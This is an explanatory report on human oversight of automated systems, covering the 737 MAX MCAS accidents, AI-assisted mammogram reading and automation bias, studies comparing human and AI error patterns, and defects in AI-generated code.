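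In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that it worked in the background and that existing procedures covered its failure. The FAA agreed. Boeing also failed to update one of its safety documents when it made MCAS more powerful, so some FAA specialists may not have known about the change. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own staff, and KNKT judged the FAA's supervision of them insufficient.

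The design explains more than the other factors because it was common to both accidents. The Ethiopian aircraft belonged to another airline and had a different sensor fault, and its crew did use the cut-out switches. Sensors inevitably fail occasionally and crews vary in skill, so a design has too little safety margin if the aircraft needs perfect maintenance or an above-average crew to survive one sensor failure.

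Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS and traced the sensor fault to an electrical problem. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but thought a bird had probably struck the sensor, and it objected that the report neglected the crew's performance.

### What changed afterwards

The FAA first responded in November 2018 with an emergency directive that described the symptoms to pilots and instructed them to leave the cut-out switches in the cut-out position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian accident happened four months later. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with redesigned software.

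MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ too much. It moves the stabiliser only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can still hold the nose up with the column alone. The alert about disagreeing sensors now works on every 737 MAX. These changes partly meet Bainbridge's requirement that automatic systems should fail obviously, and they make recovery depend much less on pilots diagnosing the fault quickly.

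Pilots must also train for an MCAS failure in a simulator before they fly the aircraft. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the new procedures and training with airline pilots of varied experience. This was more realistic than using test pilots, who usually know far more about an aircraft's design.

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law bars the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature to a manufacturer's staff until the agency has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour. The law also required airliner designs approved after December 2022 to have an alerting system that helps pilots decide what to do first. Aircraft already in service did not have to add one, although the NTSB had recommended such tools for airliners generally.

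Two more versions of the 737 MAX were still awaiting approval when that deadline came, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required an additional check on the angle-of-attack readings, calculated from other data, and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Airlines must fit both to their existing 737 MAX aircraft within three years of the approval of the largest version, the MAX 10.

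Boeing lists no other 737 MAX destroyed in an accident up to the end of 2025. Per million departures, the MAX has had 0.27 fatal accidents in which the aircraft was destroyed, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737s. With two crashes, that rate implies about 7.4 million departures, over which the previous generation would be expected to have 0.6 such accidents. The clean record since 2020 is therefore encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The stronger reason for confidence is that one faulty sensor can no longer set off the same sequence.

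## AI and radiologists reading mammograms

People who read mammograms, the X-ray images taken in breast screening, can look for as long as they like and still miss cancers. Screening programmes invite healthy women every few years, and a reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so nearly all the images are normal.

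Many countries use double reading, in which two people judge each mammogram and colleagues settle any disagreement by arbitration. In *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*, Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013) found that two British readers disagreed on 57 of 670 cancers. The second reader had spotted 69% of the 57, so a single reader would have missed about 39 more cancers, or 6% of the total.

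A false negative is a mammogram that readers judge clear although the woman has cancer. Some of these cancers are later found as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Interval cancers therefore give screening programs a later count of their undetected errors, which most fields lack. The count is too high, though, because some interval cancers were not visible at screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers found visible signs in 37 (31%) and nothing in the other 82.

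### The MASAI trial

Some of the best evidence on AI in screening comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

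| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper that gives the detection figures, reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. That is about what one would expect if nine in ten mammograms had one reader instead of two.

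The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers wanted to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and narrowly did. The trial doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers, although the AI group also had fewer of the more dangerous ones, such as invasive cancers (75 against 89).

The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because extra detections raise sensitivity even if interval cancers do not fall. With interval cancers unchanged at 1.76 per 1,000 women, the extra detections would still have raised it to about 78%. Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have been found in later rounds, and some might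 never have harmed anyone. The expert panel considers the benefit real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

In this trial, automation halved much of the checking without a detectable increase in undetected errors. The trial measured how the software and radiologists performed together, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

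### Which cancers each side misses

AI and radiologists miss many of the same cancers. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined 454 cancers that appeared in the other breast of women who had already had breast cancer. The AI and the radiologists both detected 205 and both missed 145. Only the AI found 66, and only the radiologists found 38. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 85 cancers. Some of the excess must be tumours that no reader could have seen on a mammogram, since doctors found many of the cancers that both missed by ultrasound or other means.

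*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) simulated replacing the second reader with Google's software, using old mammograms from routine screening of 115,973 British women. Before arbitration, one human reader and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that two human readers had flagged. Doctors would have classed about nine in ten cancers in both groups as high-risk.

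The cancers that AI misses and those that radiologists miss differ most clearly in size. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers that AI had missed and at least one radiologist had caught with 11 that radiologists had missed and AI had caught. The median size was 9 mm for the AI's misses and 21 mm for the radiologists'. Fourteen other radiologists who described the images reported suspicious specks of calcium more often in the cancers that people had missed, and more often rated those cancers as very visible, but with 26 cases these two differences could be due to chance.

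*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found a similar gap in size. Of 95 cancers, the 8 that AI missed averaged 10 mm, while the 15 that at least one human first reader missed averaged 16 mm. Seven of the AI's 8 misses were masses. The human misses included 4 areas of uneven density, and the AI's misses included none.

In a larger Korean study, described in RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, AI missed 14% of 1,097 invasive cancers. It was more likely to miss small, slow-growing tumours and those in dense tissue or in unusual parts of the breast. Human readers also struggle with small tumours in dense tissue. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* identified 13 malignant areas that an AI failed to locate, and human readers had a median error rate of 63% on the same areas.

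Most of the AI's misses seem to be familiar, inconspicuous errors, but a few are much stranger. *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment* shows a mammogram from a 53-year-old woman who had come to hospital with a lump she could feel. The radiologist saw a 3.7 cm mass, but the highest cancer probability the software gave the image was 0.85%. The paper also shows the opposite case, a 0.8 cm cancer in dense tissue that the software marked and the radiologist did not see.

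### Whether readers recover the AI's misses

Radiologists in the Korean study caught about two-thirds of the cancers that AI missed, but radiologists may catch fewer once they have seen the AI's result. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked 10 experienced British readers to judge 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with AI. The set included 14 cancers that the software had actually missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

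Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer pauses per second on those images, 0.44 instead of 0.47, which suggests a less thorough search but hardly explains so large a drop. The readers also did better with AI on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. Either a general reluctance to recall women in the second session or reassurance from the software's scores would produce both changes. On one normal image in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI scored its marks only 10 and 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

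A narrower search can help when the AI points to the right place. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, another eye-tracking study, reported higher overall accuracy with AI across 150 examinations. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, readers spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, where any cancer the AI missed would be.

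Readers can also reject the AI when it is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 British women whose later health was known. Google's software replaced the second reader, and 22 readers arbitrated the cases that needed it. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the women who later had an interval cancer. After arbitration, only 8.8% would have been recalled. With two human readers, the figure fell from 15.4% to 5.9%, so arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage.

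The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had rightly flagged. They had some reason to, because the AI had not located the tumour correctly in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked its position. Arbitration also has to remove false alarms. Based on the published rates, it spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall and dismissed about 117 cancers that the first reader or the AI had flagged, or one cancer for every 33 false alarms removed.

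A Swedish trial of 54,991 women, described in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, found the same reluctance in a working clinic. Radiologists in consensus meetings recalled 14.2% of the women whom one radiologist alone had flagged, but only 4.6% of those whom AI alone had flagged. Of the women recalled, 3.4% in the first group and 22% in the second had cancer. The meetings therefore found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women flagged by a lone radiologist and 10 per 1,000 flagged by AI alone, though they recalled the AI's cases only about a third as often. The researchers suspect that radiologists mistrust the AI, but they allow that it may pick out signs that are less obvious to a person. If so, radiologists could dismiss a correct warning because they can't see what prompted it.

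### Deliberately wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how far radiologists follow bad advice. The researchers told 27 radiologists that an AI system had rated each of 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 ratings wrong.

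| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. It helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group then got more than half the ratings wrong. The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway. The choice of images seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions.

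A newer experiment in Milan found a weaker effect. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Readers who saw the AI's rating first followed it in 36% of the altered cases. The rate fell to 18% when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the software. But the heatmap session came last, so practice or growing suspicion may have contributed to the drop.

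Wrong AI advice can also change how doctors manage a patient even when they read the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees given a wrong AI estimate changed the patient's management to fit it in 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly. Checking only their ratings would not have revealed these changes.

None of these percentages applies directly to clinics. Planted errors may exaggerate the harm because they can fall on images that a radiologist would normally read correctly, whereas real AI misses are often ones that people would miss too. Readers in an experiment also know that no patient depends on them. But an experiment's high error rate may make the effect look smaller than it is, since a reader who catches several bad suggestions in one session has reason to distrust the rest, while in a clinic the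 AI may be right for weeks. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to good performance might overlook a change after a software update.

The harm from the bias also depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose it misses 14 of every 100 cancers, as in the Korean study, and readers catch those cancers at the rates that Taib and colleagues measured. Readers working alone would miss about 4 of the 14, and readers with AI between 8 and 9. To find more cancers overall, readers with AI would have to find at least 5 more of the other 86 than readers working alone. The MASAI results suggest that in practice AI support helps at least as much as it harms.

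### Why people miss rare targets

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured the low-prevalence effect by having volunteers search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. People who rarely see a target require stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner.

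Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at an American hospital missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, so that half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

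The researchers concede that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. They argue that radiologists should, if anything, try harder for patients who appear to be real, which would have narrowed the gap. False alarms were also somewhat rarer in the clinic (20% against 27%), as the low-prevalence effect predicts, though that difference could be due to chance.

The same effect could make people worse at checking any automated system whose errors become rare. The table applies the 2005 miss rates to people who check 10,000 pieces of work.

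| Errors in 10,000 items | Share missed | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 |

If automation cut errors from 1,000 to 100, checkers would miss 30 of them, compared with 16 if their miss rate had not changed. Their miss rate rises even though the kind of error is the same. At these rates, however, rarity alone can't increase the number of undetected errors, because errors fall tenfold while the miss rate less than doubles.

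The higher miss rate for rarer errors can outweigh the benefit of automation when the remaining errors are also harder to see. Suppose automation halves the errors from 1,000 to 500, and checkers would miss 28% of the new mix if errors were as common as before. That would leave 140 undetected, down from 160 before automation. But if the trend between the measured points is smooth, halving the errors raises the miss rate by about a fifth, to 34%, and about 169 errors go undetected.

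### Sending scans to one reader or two

MASAI assigned one reader to scans with low AI scores and two to those with the highest, which puts the most effort where cancer is most likely but also changes how often readers see a cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that the 10% of Norwegian scans with the highest AI scores contained 93% of the cancers that screening had detected. If screening detects 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist reading that 10% would see one in about every 22 scans, and a radiologist reading the rest would see one in about every 2,600.

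*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this kind of sorting could shift radiologists' thresholds without their noticing. Readers of high-scoring scans might become more willing to recall women, and readers of low-scoring scans less willing. Milder sorting would have little effect. Wolfe calculated in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half of scans would raise the share with cancer only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

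The low-scoring group contains few of the cancers that radiologists find, but many of those they miss. In the Norwegian data, only 38% of interval cancers fell in the top tenth of scores. Updating the software may not help much with the rest. When BreastScreen Norway compared two versions of the product used in MASAI, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

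Women with clear mammograms but a high AI risk score may benefit more from an MRI scan than from another look at the same mammogram. Hall (2026) reported in December, in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, that such women in the ScreenTrustMRI trial who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. The MRI scan also gives radiologists new evidence, so they don't have to decide whether to trust an AI's mark on a mammogram that looks normal to them.

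### Planting known targets

Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage, partly to keep screeners used to finding something. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this idea in two simulated screening experiments by adding fake targets to a search in which real ones were rare. Participants found more of the real targets, but in the second experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, so they had become more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from normal images. In a real programme, that rate would mean recalling about 200 healthy women per 1,000 to find a few cancers. The researchers concluded that the method had failed in practical terms.

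Planting cases works better as a way to measure performance. Evans and colleagues used planted cases to estimate a working clinic's miss rate without waiting years for interval cancers to appear, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. The researchers suggested using the method in routine quality checks. Each case needs a fictitious patient and has to stay out of the official records. Each radiologist saw only about eight of the 100 cases, which is enough to assess a department but not a person. To measure how well readers catch cancers that an AI misses, a hospital would need to plant cancers that its own software had missed, because the software would flag the others.

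The AI needs testing too. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software at 12 London screening sites, without letting it affect patients' care, it flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, two to three times as many as the first human readers did. They had set its threshold using scans from 2016. They noticed the excess recalls within about two weeks and adjusted the threshold, because excess recalls show up at once. Missed cancers would have taken far longer to notice, since the 9,266 women in the test had only 73 screen-detected cancers, and interval cancers can take years to appear. Clauser therefore recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of mammograms that represents its own patients.

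## Where people and AI models go wrong on the same questions

Researchers have compared the errors of people and AI models on photographs, puzzles and simple questions, as they have on mammograms. They know the right answers to these items and can give the same ones to people and models. The results show how unfamiliar AI errors are and whether those errors follow a pattern that an overseer could learn.

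### Measuring whether errors coincide

Two judges who are each right 90% of the time may fail on the same items or on entirely different ones. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure called error consistency to tell these cases apart. The measure adapts Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard statistic for agreement between raters.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of items that the two judges get right. If their errors are independent, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong should be:

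c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share on which both actually are right or both wrong, error consistency is:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means the errors coincide as often as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they always coincide. For two judges with 90% accuracy, c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 84% of items, κ is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. Out of 100 items, each judge gets 10 wrong, and they share 2 of these errors, where chance predicts 1.

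Suppose one judge is a machine and the other is a person who works out every answer independently. Any disagreement between them reveals an error, so only shared errors can go undetected. They share 2 of the machine's 10 errors if κ is 0.11 and all 10 if κ is 1. This kind of checker therefore catches more errors when the machine's errors are unlike a person's. Unfamiliar errors cause trouble mainly for checkers who read the machine's answer and look for something suspicious, a method that is much quicker and probably more common.

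Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each judge gave. Differences in accuracy also limit it. If one judge is right on 90% of items and the other on 60%, κ can't exceed about 0.29, even if the better judge is wrong only on items the worse one also gets wrong.

κ can also be high because some items are hard for everyone. For the 454 cancers in breast cancer survivors, κ between AI and radiologists works out at 0.54, partly because neither could have seen some of the tumours. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a similar effect among AI models that judged the same teammates. Differences in difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if the models erred independently.

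### Distorted images

Geirhos and his co-authors tested ten people and several image-recognition networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The overlap in errors, measured by κ (0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap), averaged 0.33 for pairs of people. It was 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the primate visual system. If each got 10 of 100 images wrong, two people would share about 4 errors, a person and ResNet-50 fewer than 2, and the two networks about 7.

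Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared more kinds of model and matched the difficulty of the images more carefully. They used existing data on distortions such as blurring and reduced contrast. These distortions have no common scale, so a simple average could mix slightly blurred pictures with unrecognisable ones. They therefore measured how far each level of each distortion lowered people's accuracy compared with undistorted images, relative to the normal variation in accuracy on those images. The 65 combinations of distortion and level fell into four bands of difficulty, and the researchers excluded the hardest, where people did no better than guessing and their errors had little in common.

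In the other bands, people's errors were more similar to each other's than to almost any model's. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, made the most human-like errors. More accurate models did not reliably make more human-like errors. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, usually outperformed older convolutional networks on undistorted images, but their errors on mildly distorted images were less like people's. On heavily distorted images, this was reversed. The study covers image classifiers and related models rather than current chatbots, and only four people saw each combination.

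### Humanity's First Exam

The most useful comparison for current chatbots is in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). These Google researchers wrote questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. Eighteen models then answered the final set, also without tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

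People correctly answered 76% of questions about mathematics and following rules, 77% of those about reasoning and language, and 84% of those about images. Models' accuracy followed the reverse order, from 98% on mathematics to 83% on images. Across 19 narrower types of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest types for people and the hardest for models.

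People made some errors that are usually associated with chatbots. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

The researchers chose the questions in a way that probably exaggerates the difference. They kept a question only if it seemed easy for a person, a model's failure on it would look absurd, and at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. These rules exclude most questions that people and models both find hard, where they would be most likely to make the same errors.

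The human percentages also cover all 315 candidate questions, while the model percentages cover only the 136 that passed later checks, one of which required at least three of the four people to answer correctly. The order of the categories is more reliable than the percentages, because the five models used to select the questions had the same order across all 315. But people might have found mathematics easier with the calculators and spreadsheets they normally use.

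### Whether AI errors cluster

Schneier and Sanders claimed in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI errors do not cluster around particular topics. *Humanity's First Exam* allows a partial test of this claim. Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the models' wrong answers, but 58% of the questions included an image, so the 73% figure overstates the clustering. The models gave wrong answers about twice as often on questions with images as on questions without them.

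The differences between categories are larger. The models were wrong on 2% of the mathematics questions and 17% of the image questions, while people's error rates ranged only from 16% to 24% across categories. On these questions, the models' errors were more concentrated by topic than people's, the opposite of what Schneier and Sanders expected.

Within a topic, however, the errors were scattered much as they described. Each question had three variants with the same logic but different details, such as names or layout. When one of the 12 best models failed any of the four versions, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. This was true of 61% to 85% of such cases, depending on the model. A reviewer who found one mistake would therefore learn little about how the model would answer a nearly identical question.

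The failures were partly systematic. In one spatial reasoning set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of the question, although reviewers had confirmed that all four versions had the same logic. Something about that version was hard for models, but a person would have struggled to guess which version it was.

Many of the wrong answers were also hard to spot. Two AI models classified the failures, and one judged 32% of them to be near misses, such as a count that was off by one, while the other judged 40% to be. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so a reviewer can't tell from these figures whether hedging is a useful warning.

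### Telling an AI error from a human one

An AI can make an error where a person would not expect one, and the error can still look like one a person would make. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

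For each wrong answer, the researchers had a language model edit a few lines of a program that solves the puzzle. They kept the edited program if it produced exactly that wrong answer, because it then represented a rule the solver might have followed. This worked for 49% of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the errors by two reasoning models, one of which they tested at three levels of effort.

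People and models made similar mistakes. Both tended to adopt rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. The most common error was relying on the wrong feature, for instance by recolouring the rightmost object when the rule was to recolour the least common one.

The researchers then trained classifiers to predict from the edits whether a person or a model had made an error. Given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, a classifier would correctly tell which was which 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the model settings that were more accurate than people, the figure was 57% to 63%, which is not reliably better than guessing. The differences between human and model edits were slight. Extra arithmetic steps appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10% to 16% of model errors, while people more often left out a single drawing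 or colouring step.

People and models differed more in which puzzles they failed than in the kinds of mistakes they made. The rank correlation between people's and a model's success rates on each puzzle was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. A person checking a model's answers would probably recognise the kind of mistake but look for it in the wrong puzzles.

These results may make AI errors look more human than they are. The classifiers received only errors that a small edit could reproduce, and the excluded errors probably include the strangest ones. Both models were also much weaker than the best available models, which now solve nearly all of these puzzles.

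A program can use signs of error that a human checker may never see, such as the probabilities an image classifier assigns to every possible label. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) trained two further models on these probabilities. The first predicts whether the classifier's answer is wrong. The second predicts whether the error is "non-human", which the paper defines as crossing a major boundary, such as mistaking a cat for a dog rather than for another breed of cat. If the models predict that the answer is wrong and the error is non-human, the system switches to the most probable label on the other side of the boundary.

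| Images | "Non-human" errors before | After | Change | Malignant cases labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 1,843 | 1,702 | −7.7% | n/a |
| Skin lesions | 220 | 145 | −34.1% | 67 before, 70 after |
| Prostate tissue | 191 | 167 | −12.6% | 136 before, 115 after |

The term "non-human" is misleading for the medical images, because doctors also mistake malignant lesions for benign ones. The term's definition is based on how serious an error is, not on data about what people get wrong. The largest improvement, on skin lesions, came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from 153 to 75, while missed malignant lesions rose slightly. The prostate result is more encouraging, since most of the reduction in errors was in missed cancers.

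### Learning where a system fails

Overseers who knew where a system fails could concentrate on those cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can learn this from experience. In an online game, workers watched objects on an assembly line while an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the answer computed without Marvin, which earned nothing. They could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

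Workers learned to recognise simple patterns in the errors of an AI system called Marvin. In one game, Marvin failed on all small circles and nothing else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. That worker made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds. Workers scored lower when Marvin failed on two separate groups of objects, or when the objects had more features to consider.

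Workers found irregular errors harder to learn. They still improved when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects in one group and never failed on others. When it failed on 85% of that group and 15% of all other objects, they barely improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in a given round.

Workers also had less to gain from learning this last pattern. Accepting pays on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. At 85%, a worker who rightly trusted Marvin would earn an average of 1 cent per object, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed outside the group. Some workers may have sensibly avoided the risk.

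The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* resemble this harder pattern, since they are more common on image questions but also occur on others, and most image questions don't produce them. In Bansal and colleagues' game, workers learned after every round whether they had chosen correctly, whereas a real overseer who misses an error may never find out. The results may also overstate people's ability to learn, because the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude those who weren't trying.

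A more recent experiment suggests that people don't treat strange errors as a special warning. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

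The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the number of failures had only a modest effect. A fair bid based only on the tool's success rate would drop from 45 cents after one failure to 25 cents after five. But the participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may also have been allowing for their own mistakes.

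Anthis and colleagues measured how much people were willing to rely on the tool, but did not report whether people learned which diagrams it would get wrong. They suggest that future studies vary how easy the error pattern is to learn. Evidence on this question is still thin, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

### When an update changes the errors

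When a developer updates a system, what people have learned about it can stop being true. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) explains that users form their view of a system's competence over many interactions. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a more accurate version of an AI could make its users perform worse, because it made new mistakes on cases where they had learned to trust it. They measure an update's backward compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

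In an invented example, a system judges 100 objects and gets all 10 small circles wrong and the other 90 objects right. Its users have learned this, so they check every small circle, accept everything else, and catch every error. An update then fixes the small circles but introduces errors on 5 large squares. The system now makes half as many errors, and it still gets 85 of the original 90 right, a backward compatibility of 94%. But users who haven't noticed the change still check only the small circles, so they miss all 5 errors.

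Developers can reduce this problem by training the updated model with a penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. This may lower its accuracy somewhat, but Bansal and colleagues argue that a small loss can be worthwhile if people then catch more of the remaining errors.

Changing a model's settings can also change where it fails. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with different amounts of reasoning before each answer, and estimated how often it would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times in a row.

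| Gemini 4 Carbon | Mathematics and following rules | Images |
|---|---|---|
| High reasoning effort | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Low reasoning effort | 55.1% | 66.8% |

At high effort, a user could reasonably learn to trust the model's mathematics and check its answers about images. At low effort, the model is less reliable on mathematics than on images, so a user who switched to low effort and kept the same habits would leave the less reliable answers unchecked.

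If developers told users about a system's weak points, users would not have to discover changes in its reliability through their own mistakes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system on different groups of cases and show users how it performs on each. A developer could repeat those tests for every update and setting, and tell users which groups the system had become less reliable on.

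## Human and AI review of AI-written code and text

Few people who use AI to write code or text receive a list of its weak points, so they must check each piece of work for errors. They can read it, run automatic checks on it, or ask a second AI system to review it. How well these methods work depends on which errors the AI makes and how its developers trained it.

### Defects in human and AI code

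Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The human samples came from over 17,000 GitHub projects. Three AI models (ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder) wrote their own versions from the descriptions attached to the human code. The researchers then checked all the samples with static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it and reports anything that matches a list of known faults.

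The models' code was shorter, simpler and more repetitive than people's. Its typical defects were mistakes in assigning values to variables, code that did nothing, and leftover debugging lines. People's code more often had tangled logic and poor handling of unexpected conditions. On average, the models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than people in Python but about 22,000 more in Java. They also produced more samples with security vulnerabilities, about 5,000 more in Python and 18,000 more in Java. The vulnerabilities included passwords written directly into the code and openings that let an attacker run commands.

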